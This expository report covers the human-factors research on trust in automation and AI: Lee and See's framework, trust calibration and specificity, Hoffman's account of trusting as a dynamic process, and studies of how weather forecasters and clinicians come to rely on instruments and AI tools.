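# Trusting as a process: how people come to rely on automation and AI

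## What is trust in automation, and how does it differ from reliance?

Trust in automation is a subject within human factors, the study of how people work with machines and how to design machines that suit them. People hand over parts of their work to autopilots, alarms, navigation aids and, more recently, artificial intelligence, sometimes too much and sometimes too little. Since the 1970s and 1980s, researchers have looked for part of the explanation in the user's attitude to the machine, which they call "trust", a word borrowed from the study of human relationships.

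Much of the later work starts from Lee and See's (2004) review, *Trust in Automation*, which defines automation as technology that "actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions, or controls processes." This definition covers both a controller on a factory pump and a program that recommends a diagnosis. The review defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, meaning any person or machine that acts on someone's behalf, will help achieve their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. Both conditions matter because a user who can check every output without effort, or who loses nothing when an output is wrong, has little need for trust.

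Reliance is the act of using a machine, following its advice or delegating a task to it, regardless of how the person feels about it. A machine's trustworthiness is how well it actually does what people rely on it for under given conditions.

Trust and reliance can occur separately, as they do for a driver with a navigation app. In a foreign city at night, she relies on the app even though she stopped trusting it after it took her down two closed roads, because she has no map and no better idea of the way. At home she trusts the same app for local traffic but leaves it off on the way to work because she knows the route. Whether she uses it depends largely on how confident she is in her own knowledge. Similarly, in a 1997 experiment that Lee and See review, a navigation aid's errors reduced both trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

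### From industrial plants to misuse and disuse

The early research concerned supervisory control. In this arrangement an automatic controller runs a process, such as the heating of milk in a pasteurization plant, while a person sets its targets, watches it and takes over when something goes wrong. The supervisor must keep deciding whether to leave the controller alone. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested in 1975 that trust might shape this decision as it shapes dealings between people. (More capable AI has since strained the picture of one human supervising one machine on a well-defined task, as Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, point out. The Lee of that paper is Jessica Lee, not the John Lee of the 2004 review.)

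Fieldwork gave the idea some support. In 1988, Shoshana Zuboff, who studied the arrival of computers in industrial workplaces, described how some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers. One operator, who used to judge a boiler by its sound, its smells and the color of its fire, told her that being at a distance from them was uncomfortable.

In 1987, Bonnie Muir explicitly extended ideas about trust between people to machines. She drew on psychologists' studies of romantic partners, which described trust as developing in three stages. A person first finds the partner predictable, then dependable, and finally has faith in them. Muir proposed that trust in a machine grows through similar stages. She and Neville Moray later tested her model in two experiments on a simulated industrial process, published in 1996 as *Trust in automation. Part II*. Models of trust between people captured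 some important aspects of trust in machines, but the operators' ratings of trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was.

For the operators, faith mattered early, followed by dependability and then predictability, which is the reverse of the order for couples. Lee and See plausibly suggest that faith came first because the operators had read a description of what the automation was for before they had seen it do anything.

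Meanwhile, other researchers had concentrated on the errors people make with automation, whatever the attitude behind them. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley set out four terms that are still in general use:

- Use is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off.
- Misuse is overreliance, which leads to poor monitoring or biased decisions.
- Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation.
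- Abuse is the automation of a function by designers and managers without proper regard for the effects on human performance.

Unlike the rest, abuse is the fault of the people who build or install the system, and it can encourage both misuse and disuse by operators.

Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and trace many of them to designers who ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose a fault is present in one of every 10,000 checks, and an alarm catches 99 percent of faults but also sounds in 1 percent of the checks where there is no fault. In 10,000 checks, it will sound about once for a real fault and about 100 times when there is none. Although this detector is accurate by the usual measures, an operator who starts to ignore it is responding to the experience that nearly all its alarms are false.

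Misuse has led to the better-known accidents. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in after the automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for a day before running aground. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) treated both misuse and disuse as frequent errors in *A Framework of Automation Use*, published by the US Army Research Laboratory. A designer therefore cannot solve the problem simply by making people trust automation more.

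### Why Lee and See treat trust as an attitude

The 2004 review had to address conflicting definitions of trust. The most widely used at the time came from research on organizations. In 1995, Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something important to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. This definition makes trust an intention. Other researchers defined it as a behavior, or as the state of risk someone enters by depending on others.

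Lee and See sort out these definitions using Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen's standard model from social psychology, in which beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behavior. They classify trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavior, because other factors also affect whether trust leads to reliance. An operator may trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to set it up, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect the choice. Researchers who count reliance as trust will mistake the effects of these other factors for effects of trust.

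People's stated preferences can fail to predict whether they rely on automation. In a 2002 study that Lee and See review, people were more likely to disuse an automated aid than a human one, even though their own reports suggested that they preferred the automated aid.

Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, finds no consensus in the literature on how to define trust. His own definition includes use: trust is a propensity to accept vulnerability and use the automation nevertheless, which researchers can measure through stated intentions or actions. He is firmer on the difference between trust and trustworthiness. He assigns five of his seven attributes to the machine (statistical reliability, usefulness, robustness, understandability and the communication of what it will do next) and two to the user (familiarity and dependence). Which attribute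 matters most depends on the context. Reliability is nearly all that matters for the mechanism that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, while a buyer may return a working espresso machine because it is ugly.

### Performance, process and purpose

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman identified ability, integrity and benevolence as three grounds for trusting a person. Lee and See use a matching set for machines, which John Lee developed with Moray in 1992.

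Performance is what the automation does, now and in the past. An operator who has watched a controller hold the right temperature for a month has evidence of its performance. Process is how the automation works and whether its method suits the situation. The operator may know that the controller reacts to a single sensor, and so expect trouble when that sensor gets dirty. Purpose is why the designers built the automation and what they meant it for. An operator who learns that the designers meant the controller for steady running, not for starting up the plant, has a reason for caution that a month of good steady running would not have revealed.

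People also reason from one of these bases to another, for example from good performance to a sound method. Trust tends to be stable when it rests on several bases and can collapse quickly when it rests on only one. Lee and See add that people judge this evidence by category and reputation as well as by calculation, and that they respond emotionally when a machine confirms or violates their expectations. In one experiment, people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted the effect, even though the alarm was no better.

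The comparison with human trust is weakest when it comes to purpose, because a machine has no loyalty or goodwill toward its user, and any intentions are those of its designers. Trust between people is also mutual, since each person is aware of what the other thinks of them. An experiment from 2000 tested whether this awareness matters. Participants ran a simulated pasteurization plant and could hand over control of a pump, either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator. The same automatic controller ran the pump in both conditions. People who thought that others saw them as less trustworthy were more likely to delegate to the supposed human, but no more or less likely to delegate to the machine. Trust in the partner predicted delegation to the machine better than delegation to the supposed human, possibly because operators felt that final responsibility was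 theirs alone when the partner was a machine.

### The loop from trust to reliance and back

The most influential part of the framework is a feedback loop. Information about the automation shapes the user's beliefs, and those beliefs shape trust. Whether the user intends to rely on the automation depends on trust, self-confidence, workload, perceived risk and the effort of engaging it. Time pressure or a mistake in setting up the system may still keep the user from acting on that intention. If the user does rely on the automation, they see how it performs, which gives them new information about it.

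Small differences in trust can grow in such a loop. Suppose two operators start using the same automatic controller, and one is slightly more inclined to trust it. She switches it on, sees it work and trusts it more. Her colleague keeps to manual control, so he learns nothing new about the controller and has no reason to change his mind. After a few weeks, they may hold firmly opposite views of the same controller. Lee and See suggest that this may explain the large differences between individuals in trust experiments.

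The strength of the effect depends on the type of automation. A user can ignore an aid that highlights possible targets on a screen and still notice how often it is right, but can see how well a pump controller works only when someone lets it run the pump. This may be one reason trust in such a controller doesn't recover fully after its reliability improves. The loop can also cause problems when trust is high, because people tend to check the system less often and so may miss its occasional faults.

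### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See want trust to fit the machine rather than simply increase, and they describe this fit in several ways.

Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and the machine's trustworthiness. If an aid for reading medical images is right in 75 of 100 cases, a doctor who expects it to be right in 95 overtrusts it, and a doctor who expects it to be right in only 50 distrusts it. Overtrust may lead to misuse, and distrust may lead to disuse.

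Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose the same aid is right 95 times in 100 on sharp images, 75 times on ordinary ones and 55 times on blurred ones, and all three kinds are equally common. A doctor who expects 75 correct answers in 100 on every kind of image has the average right, but she will rely on the aid too much when the image is blurred and too little when it is sharp.

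Functional specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to particular functions instead of the system as a whole. A driver with high functional specificity might trust a car to keep its speed but not to stay in its lane. Operators in simulated plants have shown some functional specificity, since a fault in one controller did not lower their trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it.

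Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in capability over time or across situations. A driver who trusts lane-keeping on a dry afternoon should trust it less an hour later, when snow has covered the markings. In practice, trust lags behind such changes. Lee and See report that a first-order differential equation can describe how trust changes. The simplest such equation is dT/dt = (C − T)/τ, where T is the person's present trust, C is the level of trust that the machine's current performance supports, and τ is a time constant. Trust changes fastest when the gap between T and C is widest, and about 63 percent of the gap closes in one time constant, so a large τ means low temporal specificity. In an experiment by Lee and Moray, a similar time-series model accounted for between 60 and 86 percent of the variance in operators' reliance patterns, a strong result, though it comes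 from a simplified plant in a laboratory.

The image-reading example makes comparing trust with a machine's accuracy look easier than it is. It expresses the doctor's trust as an expected number of correct answers, but trust is an attitude and has no natural unit to compare with accuracy. Choosing a rating scale or a measure of reliance is a separate problem.

The framework leads to a design distinction between trustworthy automation, which performs well, and "trustable" automation, which helps people judge when to rely on it. The two can conflict, because the best-performing algorithm may be too complex for its users to understand. Lee and See think a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be the better choice, but they do not say how often.

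### Hoffman and his co-authors

John Lee also contributed to later work that questioned the idea of trust as a single attitude. With Robert Hoffman, David Woods and others, he wrote *The Dynamics of Trust in Cyberdomains* (Hoffman, Lee and colleagues, 2009), an article about trust in networked computing. Hoffman and Woods are associated with cognitive systems engineering, which treats the people and machines in a workplace as one joint system and studies how that system copes with difficult work. A related field, macrocognition, studies how people at work make sense of confusing situations, notice problems, replan and coordinate with others, often under time pressure. Researchers with this background spend much of their time watching experienced people deal with technology that works well on some days and badly on others. Hoffman and his colleagues came to prefer the verb "trusting" to the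 noun "trust" through this kind of work.

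## Why do Hoffman and colleagues speak of trusting instead of trust?

Hoffman and colleagues proposed the verb "trusting" in a 2009 article about computer networks that may be under attack. Defenders patch one weakness and attackers find another, so "the window of vulnerability never closes." An intruder may even keep a network running smoothly to alter its data unnoticed. People who work on such a network cannot decide once and for all whether to trust it, because its trustworthiness may change without any visible sign. Hoffman and colleagues argue that trust in any automation is similarly unsettled, even when nobody is attacking it.

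### The argument

Hoffman and colleagues list six things that "trust" can refer to: an attitude toward the other party, a judgment that this party is trustworthy, an expectation about its behavior, a feeling such as faith in it, the party's own intention to act in one's interests, and a personal trait of trusting more or less readily. They call this a consensus on what trust is, but it looks more like agreement that the word has many uses. For instance, the list includes both a trait of the person who trusts and an intention of the party being trusted. Lee and See dealt with the same variety by defining trust as the attitude and separating it from its causes and effects. Hoffman and colleagues conclude instead that trust is "a family of relations, certainly not a single relation."

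Each of these relations is about something in particular. People can trust a machine's information, trust it with something valuable or trust it to act, and they may do one without the others. An assessment of a machine may therefore end in a judgment about which roles and tasks it can handle, rather than a single yes or no. People can also distinguish between tasks within a single job. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Trust* (2018), the psychologist Adam Waytz said that people accept a robotic surgeon, but not if they hear that the surgeon's job is also to be compassionate.

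The relations also depend on circumstances, a point that other researchers have made while still using the noun "trust". *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) describes a framework in which people misjudge decision aids for temporary, context-specific reasons. In this framework, operators misjudge an aid because they don't understand which conditions make it perform well or badly, not because they always trust too much or too little.

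Trust can also grow, decay and recover. Early false alarms can make it hard for an operator to develop trust later, though explaining why the alarms occur can reduce this effect. Based on research on apology and forgiveness in online transactions, Hoffman and colleagues raise the possibility that a repaired relationship could be stronger than one that never broke down.

Finally, one person can hold justified and unjustified trust, and justified and unjustified mistrust, in the same machine. Novices sometimes assume that computers are infallible and are then at a loss when the computer gives feedback that seems wrong. They need help to move toward justified mistrust. Experienced workers can become jaded and may need information that moves them back toward justified trust. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018), a later report on how to evaluate AI systems that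 explain themselves, adds that a user may trust a system for some tasks while mistrusting it for others, and that in complex work this mixture is "undoubtedly the norm." The report supports this claim with earlier writing on such work, not with a count of users.

The 2009 article attributes both unjustified trust and unjustified mistrust to the fact that workers often cannot see what governs the technology's activity. Hoffman and colleagues call this Mr. Weasley's Law, after the father in the Harry Potter novels who warns his daughter about thinking objects whose brains she cannot see. A companion law holds that people who lack an explanation will make one up, so their understanding of the machine is probably incomplete and partly wrong. Both laws are generalizations about complex work, and the article reports no experiment designed to test them.

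### Seven relations in one user

Hoffman and colleagues describe seven possible relations between a user and automation, without claiming that the list is complete. This report uses "negative trust" and "swift negative trust" for the two relations they call "antitrust" and "swift antitrust".

| Relation | How the user takes the machine's actions | How certain the user is |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional trust | As correct | Certain |
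| Skeptical trust | Some as possibly correct | Somewhat certain |
| Circumscribed trust | As correct for the time being, or for one class of functions | Certain within those limits |
| Contingent trust | As correct, depending on the circumstances | Certain, depending on the circumstances |
| Negative trust | Some as possibly correct, while expecting others to be wrong | Certain that the machine will fail and need a workaround |
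| Swift trust | As correct, because the situation is urgent | Somewhat certain |
| Swift negative trust | Any of them as possibly wrong | Certain that the machine will mislead |

Unconditional and skeptical trust could be two points on a scale of confidence, but circumscribed and contingent trust each combine full confidence with a condition, which a point on that scale can't show.

Suppose a hospital pharmacist starts using a program that checks prescriptions for wrong doses and dangerous drug combinations. In her first week she accepts whatever it shows, because the hospital bought it and her supervisor uses it. Hoffman and colleagues would call this swift trust and consider it unjustified, because she has no experience with the program yet. After a month her trust is circumscribed, meaning that she trusts the program fully for adults but not for children, whose doses she has twice had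 to correct. Her trust is contingent for patients with kidney disease, because she has noticed that the program gets the dose right only when the laboratory results are from the same day. She is skeptical of its checks on newly approved drugs and looks up every dose herself.

During an emergency with a child one night, she follows the dose on the screen because she has no time to check it. A few weeks later, after a software update, the program fails to flag a tenfold overdose of a common painkiller. She now doubts everything it shows. Her mistrust of the doses is justified, but she also mistrusts the warnings about drug combinations without good reason, since the update did not change them. By the end of the year she has settled into negative trust. She still uses the program every day, but she keeps a printed dose chart in the drawer because she knows the program will freeze at some point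 during a busy shift.

In other work from 2013, Hoffman distinguished default from deliberative trusting, and absolute from contingent trusting. In her first week, the pharmacist trusted the program by default, without thinking about it. Her rule about same-day laboratory results came from deliberation. It also made her trust contingent, since absolute trust would not have depended on the age of the results.

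*Metrics for Explainable AI* gives a similar, shorter example. A cautious user gets a good explanation from an image classifier and comes to trust it, with good reason. The classifier then makes a mistake that no human would make, and the user becomes skeptical of all its classifications. After further explanations and some exploration of how the system performs, the user trusts it appropriately again. Like the pharmacist's year, this example is hypothetical.

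The categories are rough. A rule such as "adults but not children" could count as circumscribed trust, since it marks off a class of functions, or as contingent trust, since it depends on who the patient is. The 2009 article is also inconsistent about negative trust. It defines the term as certainty that the technology will at some point fail, but elsewhere describes it as unjustified mistrust. The second description doesn't fit the pharmacist, whose expectation is justified because her program does freeze. The first definition is more useful because it describes a user who expects trouble, prepares for it and keeps working with the machine.

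### Where the comparison with human trust helps and where it fails

Hoffman and colleagues describe trust between people as "both fundamentally and subtly different" from trust in automation, but they still compare the two. People often behave as if technology were a social partner. They read the 2000 pump experiment as showing that the two kinds of trust change in qualitatively similar ways. In both cases, it also matters whether one can tell the other party, a colleague or a program, to do the task differently.

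The comparison has also suggested how trust might develop. *Trust as Extended Control* (2021) cites an early study in which operators' trust in new technology began with trial and error, moved to understanding how the technology worked, and ended in something like faith. Psychologists had found a similar order in couples. Muir and Moray's operators, however, showed the reverse order, starting with faith. Both findings fit the 2009 article, in which trust can grow slowly into a stable faith, or swift trust can give way to contingent trust as the user sees the machine in different situations.

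The table in the 2009 article has a separate column for trust between people, which shows how it differs from trust in machines. Someone with negative trust in another person takes everything that person asserts as false and potentially misleading, while someone with negative trust in a machine expects it to be right some of the time. People may also suddenly stop trusting someone when events reveal that person's real intentions, but a machine has no intentions of its own.

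Trust between people also involves more than predicting what the other person will do. At the National Academies workshop, the psychologist David Dunning described a game that researchers had run nearly 4,000 times. One player receives $5 and can keep it or pass it to a stranger. If the player passes it on, it becomes $20, and the stranger either returns $10 or keeps everything. Players guessed on average that only about 45 percent of strangers would return the money, yet most players passed on their $5. About 80 percent of strangers did return the money. Dunning took the players' choices to mean that part of trust does not depend on a person's tolerance for risk, and pointed to social pressures that researchers do not fully understand. Such pressures probably have little effect on whether a pharmacist checks a dose on a screen, though she may feel them toward the colleague who recommended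 the program.

Menus and other graphic features of a display strongly affect how people misuse or underuse automation, and they have no counterpart in human relationships. A cartoon assistant or a friendly face on the screen can encourage unjustified trust by making a machine seem like a partner.

After these warnings, Hoffman and colleagues surprisingly describe trust across a whole workplace as an expectation of reciprocity from human or machine agents. Reciprocity here means that one agent gives up some benefit so that both end up better off, which a machine can do without goodwill. Low trust between units of an organization can also be useful, because it can signal that the organization needs more resources or a different arrangement to adapt. Browne and colleagues also consider the organization in *Trust in Clinical AI*. They object that studies tend to pair one clinician with one prototype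 outside the clinic, and so miss the organizational processes in which trusting takes place.

### Trusting as an emergent

To explain how so many relations could arise in one user, *An Integrated Model of Macrocognitive Work and Trust in Automation* (Hoffman, 2013) joins two existing models of how experts work. In the first, people make sense of a situation by fitting data into a frame, which is a provisional account of what is going on. They question or replace the frame when the data do not fit. In the second, called "flexecution" (flexible execution), people revise their goals while they pursue them. Hoffman applies each model once to the world and once to the technology through which the worker sees and acts on it.

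This gives four activities, and the pharmacist might do all of them in a few minutes. She tries to work out whether a patient's kidneys are failing and whether the program has read today's laboratory result. She changes the prescription, and she enters the missing result by hand so that the program can check the new dose. Hoffman locates trust in the interplay between making sense of the world and making sense of the technology, and reliance in the interplay between acting on the world and operating the technology. The activities run in parallel, in closed loops with no fixed beginning or end. A surprise often sets them off, but a person can be surprised only if they already had some frame.

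Trusting is "emergent" in this model because it arises from the interaction of these activities and is not a component of any one of them. Hoffman developed the idea in a 2017 book chapter, *A Taxonomy of Emergent Trusting in the Human-Machine Relationship*. In *Trusting as an Emergent*, published online in October 2024 and in print in July 2026, he used it to argue against two ways of modeling trust in AI: listing the factors that influence it and proposing how designers can build it in. He also distinguished trust from reliance and criticized current design principles for trustworthy AI.

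Trusting can be emergent and still be shaped by designers. Traffic jams emerge from the behavior of many drivers, yet engineers reduce them by controlling the rate at which cars enter a highway. The 2009 article itself cites a consistent finding that people trust automation more, and more appropriately, when they can understand what it does, why it does it and what its designers intended. Designers can therefore influence trust by supplying this information.

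Hoffman's claim is more defensible in a weaker form, that designers cannot specify the result. They can make a program more accurate and show the date of the laboratory result next to each dose, but they cannot decide whether the program will handle a pharmacist's first serious case well. Two pharmacists with the same screen may end up relating to it very differently. This weaker claim is close to Lee and See's case for "trustable" automation.

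### Is an attitude not dynamic already?

The leading accounts of trust as an attitude or an intention also cover how it changes. Lee and See's model is a feedback loop, and John Lee also co-authored the 2009 article. At the National Academies workshop, Roger Mayer described a similar loop in his own model, in which the outcome of taking a risk leads a person to reassess how trustworthy the other party is. In his view, this loop and a person's stable general propensity to trust together explain how trust evolves.

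More recent work commonly describes trust as changing. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) keeps Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude and presents a framework in which operators adjust their trust in real time. *From Micro-Cognition to Self-Construction* (2026), a review of psychological theories in computing, calls trust "a dynamically evolving process." Everett, Claessens and colleagues, reviewing research on trust in AI, describe trust as dynamic and contextual but distinguish it from trusting behavior. *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024) lists short-lived influences on trust such as workload, risk and mood. Hoffman's view that trust changes with time and context is therefore no longer distinctive. His 2013 complaint that models typically regard trust as a state is fair only in the sense that many of them carry forward a level of trust and describe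 what raises or lowers it.

The variety of trust relations has other possible explanations. The philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo (2017), in *Trusting Digital Technologies Correctly*, argues that trust is a property of relations that changes how they proceed, and not itself a relation. In her example, Alice tells Bob that the grocery store down the road is closed for the day. Their relation is communication, and if Bob trusts Alice, he doesn't need to walk there to check. On this view the pharmacist has many relations with her program, such as asking it for information and delegating checks to it, but trust could be the same property in each. Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, use a meta-analysis to look for what the many competing definitions, models and questionnaires share. If they are right to expect convergence, some of the variety comes from researchers'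 instruments and not from users. However, common patterns in questionnaire answers would not show that a user has only one relation to a machine.

What remains of the process view is a claim about how much one must know about a user to predict what the user will do. In the technical sense, a state is a summary of the past that is sufficient for predicting what comes next. Let x be a person's present trust, c the circumstances (the task, the workload, the person's self-confidence), h the history and reasons behind that trust, and R the event that the person relies on the machine next time. Trust is a state in this sense if

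P(R | x, c) = P(R | x, c, h),

which means that once x and c are known, h does not improve the prediction. If x can be a single rating, Hoffman is wrong about the facts. If x has to be a list of ratings, one for each kind of task, he is right that trust is plural, but the list is still a set of attitudes that vary over time, and the verb "trusting" adds only a reminder. The process view adds something of substance if history and reasons still improve the prediction after researchers have measured all those ratings.

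An experiment could test for this difference by comparing pharmacists who give the program the same high rating for adult doses. Suppose one has worked out that it fails when laboratory results are old, and another has only heard that it is good. The program then makes an error because of an old result. On Hoffman's account, the first pharmacist should keep relying on it when results are fresh, while the second should become wary of it in general. If pairs matched on their ratings responded to the error in the same way, the kinds of trust in the 2009 table would not help predict how people respond to such errors.

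A difference between the two pharmacists would count against any model that carries forward only ratings. It would not refute Lee and See, who already expect trust to be more stable when it has more than one basis. To distinguish Hoffman's view from theirs, researchers would have to show that making sense of a machine matters in itself. They could let some users choose which cases to test the program on and show other users the same cases and results. A model in which trust responds only to the evidence predicts no difference between the groups. If the users who chose their own tests became better at telling when to rely on the program, trusting would be partly something people do.

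The 2013 paper offers more modest evidence. Hoffman went back to transcripts of weather forecasters' reasoning and coded them using the four activities in his model. Forecasters tended to question a frame before deciding to keep it, as the model predicts, and some made major changes to their plans because of justified mistrust in their technology. The coding shows that researchers can trace trust and reliance as a task unfolds, but not that a simpler model would have missed anything. A model whose loops can start anywhere is also compatible with many sequences. More unexpectedly, attention to the technology did not seem to distract forecasters from the weather. They considered the limits of their instruments as part of working out what the weather was doing. Hoffman proposed this pattern as a hypothesis for further study.

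## How does trusting develop during real work?

Weather forecasters are good subjects for studying trusting because they see most of the weather through instruments and computer programs. In *Masters of Uncertainty*, Daipha describes the shift-change briefing at one forecasting office. The departing forecaster uses the screens to explain the day's weather problems to the incoming one. The briefing also covers equipment that isn't working properly, and forecasters introduce the two topics as "weather wise" and "equipmentwise." During the shift, the topics are harder to separate because a strange shape on the radar could be a storm or a fault. Hoffman's 2013 model, which combines two earlier models of expert work, describes how people deal with both possibilities while working.

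### Fitting data to a frame

In the first of these, the Data/Frame model, people fit what they notice into a frame, or provisional account of the situation. *A Resources Model for Distributed Sensemaking* says this model has the most traction among researchers of naturalistic decision making, who study how people make decisions in their normal work. Klein, Moon and Hoffman (2006) write in *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2* that the frame may be minimal at first. People use it to judge which facts matter, and they fill it in or change it based on those facts.

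Suppose a forecaster expects the afternoon's scattered storms to die out after sunset. At six o'clock the radar shows one growing over a county to the north, and this surprise leads her to question her frame. She can keep it, perhaps by explaining the new echo as a quirk of the radar, or replace it with one in which the storm lasts into the night. She may miss a dangerous storm if she keeps her frame, or alarm the county needlessly if she drops it because of a false echo.

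The radar's beam points slightly upward and the Earth curves away beneath it, so at 100 kilometers even a low beam is about a kilometer and a half above the ground. The radar can miss shallow rain, or detect rain that evaporates before it lands, so she compares it with satellite images, lightning data and weather stations.

This comparison can matter a lot, as an invented example shows. Suppose a storm grows on 100 out of 1,000 similar evenings. The radar shows growth on 90 of those 100 evenings, and also on 45 of the 900 when no storm is growing, so its echo is right 90 times in 135, or 67 percent of the time. Satellite images show a growing cloud on 72 of the 90 evenings with a correct echo and on 9 of the 45 with a false one. The echo is therefore right 89 percent of the time (72 of 81) when the satellite agrees with the radar, and 33 percent of the time (18 of 54) when it doesn't.

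A forecaster who follows these numbers will believe the radar one evening and doubt it the next. She does this without changing her opinion of the radar's error rates, so a fixed attitude could produce what looks like the changing trust that Hoffman describes. Her trust in the radar itself changes only if she revises that opinion, for instance after learning that echoes over this county are often false. Researchers who record only which outputs people accept or reject therefore can't tell whether those people's trust in the machine is changing.

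### Changing the goal along the way

The second model, Flexecution, allows for goals that change during the work. Gary Klein set it out in two articles from 2007. Much AI research on planning instead assumes a complete description of the situation in advance and looks for a sequence of actions that will provably reach a well-defined goal. The forecaster may start her shift intending to write a routine evening forecast. After the surprise at six, her goal becomes deciding whether to warn the northern county. When she learns of an outdoor concert there, she decides to give its organizers as much notice as possible, even if that raises the risk of a false alarm.

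In the forecaster's case, Hoffman's four linked activities look like this:

| | The weather | The technology |
|---|---|---|
| Making sense | Is the storm growing? | Is the echo real, and how low does the beam reach over that county? |
| Acting | Warning the county | Switching to a radar with a lower view, and entering the warning in the software |

Trust is in the upper row and reliance in the lower. The forecaster may rely on an echo more than she trusts it. If the second radar is out of service, she may issue the warning based on an echo she doubts, because missing a real storm would be worse than a false alarm.

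The model is a diagram of connected loops, which Hoffman offers as a starting point for computer modeling. It doesn't specify how much a doubt about the radar should reduce a forecaster's reliance on it. Lee and Moray's time-series model of plant operators did predict how much reliance would change, though for a much simpler task. So far, Hoffman's model has been more useful for labeling what people do than for predicting it.

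### What the forecasters' transcripts can show

The transcripts that Hoffman coded for his 2013 paper came from an earlier project, which Hoffman, Coffey and colleagues (2006) describe in *A Method for Eliciting, Preserving, and Sharing the Knowledge of Forecasters*. Forecasters at a naval air station in Pensacola, Florida, explained their knowledge of Gulf Coast weather so that researchers could draw it as concept maps, which are diagrams of how ideas relate to each other. The purpose was to preserve this knowledge when experts retired or moved to other posts.

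Hoffman found many cases in the transcripts of forecasters making sense of their instruments, especially the radar. They tended to question a frame before keeping it, but this only weakly supports his model, because it is hard to see how anyone could decide to keep a frame without first having some doubt about it. The paper doesn't give the number of forecasters or count the patterns, and it doesn't mention a second person checking the coding.

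Because these forecasters were experts, thinking about the instruments may not have distracted them. A trainee who has to stop and work out how high the beam is over a county may well lose track of the storm. A study that timed both groups and scored their forecasts could test this, but Hoffman's re-analysis had no such measures.

Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024) provide later, independent evidence in *Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*. They interviewed 16 forecasters at the US National Weather Service (NWS), typically for about an hour and a half. The forecasters described how they choose their tools, then examined a new AI program that predicted either large hail or the type of storm.

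The forecasters often put conditions on their trust. One said "I don't trust black boxes" and would not believe in a program before personally trying it several times. Once this forecaster trusted a model, they cared less about its inner workings, unless it was very sensitive to something such as humidity. Another described a mental library of which models do better in which kinds of weather, which is close to what Hoffman and colleagues call contingent trust. But a third was ready to adopt any model that performed well and felt no need to know how it worked.

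Before the interviews, the forecasters had rated the features of forecasting tools. At least half considered comparing a tool's output with observations, knowing how it can fail and being able to interact with it essential, both when learning the tool and when using it on shift. Most also considered examining its predictions for past cases essential when learning a new tool.

Cains and colleagues conclude that forecasters assess trustworthiness over time, which agrees with Hoffman's view. The conclusion rests on one interview with each forecaster, about their past experience and a program they had just seen. The researchers did not follow anyone through months of using the new programs, so they could not observe the process itself.

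Forecasters also said in the interviews that they had too many tools and too little time, especially during dangerous weather. Some checked after a storm whether a new tool would have helped, and one did small case studies of summer storms. Much of the testing behind their trust therefore seems to happen when nothing urgent is going on.

### Active exploration for trusting

In another 2013 article in *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, Hoffman, Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Al Underbrink proposed that machines should support this kind of testing as part of the work. They called it active exploration for trusting. A user would probe the machine's competence envelope, the range of tasks and conditions in which it performs well, including the boundaries where it starts to fail. The aim is to keep the user's expectations suited to the situation, rather than to bring trust to a fixed level.

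The article leaves these questions open for designers. How could a system help people notice when their trust in it is unjustified? How could it support justified swift mistrust, a quick and well-founded decision to stop believing it? How could it help in a novel situation, where a program may work exactly as designed and still give bad advice? And how could it provide traceback, so that a user can follow a bad result to its cause?

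In the example of the hospital pharmacist, the program missed a tenfold overdose of a painkiller after a software update, and she then doubted everything it showed. An interface for active exploration might give her a practice mode that does not affect patients' records. She enters the same overdose, and the program again fails to flag it. When she changes the prescription from a liquid to tablets, the warning appears. A few more trials show that the program misses overdoses only for liquids, and a traceback screen shows that the update changed the units in which the program reads liquid doses.

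She then enters ten drug combinations she knows are dangerous, and the program flags them all. She decides to check liquid doses by hand and to trust the combination warnings again. A better-designed program could have alerted her at the start of her shift that its dosing rules had changed, and she might then have become suspicious sooner. It could also warn her when a patient is very different from those in the developers' tests.

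Ten successful trials are weaker evidence than she may think. If the program misses 5 percent of dangerous combinations and she tests ten of them at random, the probability that it catches all ten is (1 − 0.05)^10, or about 60 percent. She would need to test 59 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one miss.

Knowing where to look can greatly reduce this number. Suppose the program misses half of the dangerous combinations that involve newly approved drugs. A pharmacist who suspects this and tries five of them has a 97 percent chance of finding a miss. Active exploration should therefore work best for experienced users, who have some idea where a machine is likely to fail. A novice may try ten easy cases and end up trusting the machine too much.

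Probing is also harder when a machine acts on the world instead of giving advice. An operator can't safely push a pump controller to its limits in a running plant. A simulator would remove the danger, but the simulated equipment may not fail under the same conditions as the real equipment.

The proposal was a research agenda, and nobody appears to have published a test of a complete system built on it. Some of its parts exist. Cains and colleagues, for example, showed some of their forecasters a web-based tool for exploring the storm program's output. In later work, Hoffman and colleagues have treated exploration mainly as a companion to explanations. To show that the proposal works, researchers would need to find that people who can probe a machine are better at telling when to rely on it than people who can't. The forecasters' wish for interactive tools is a reason to run that experiment,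 but it isn't evidence that probing would help.

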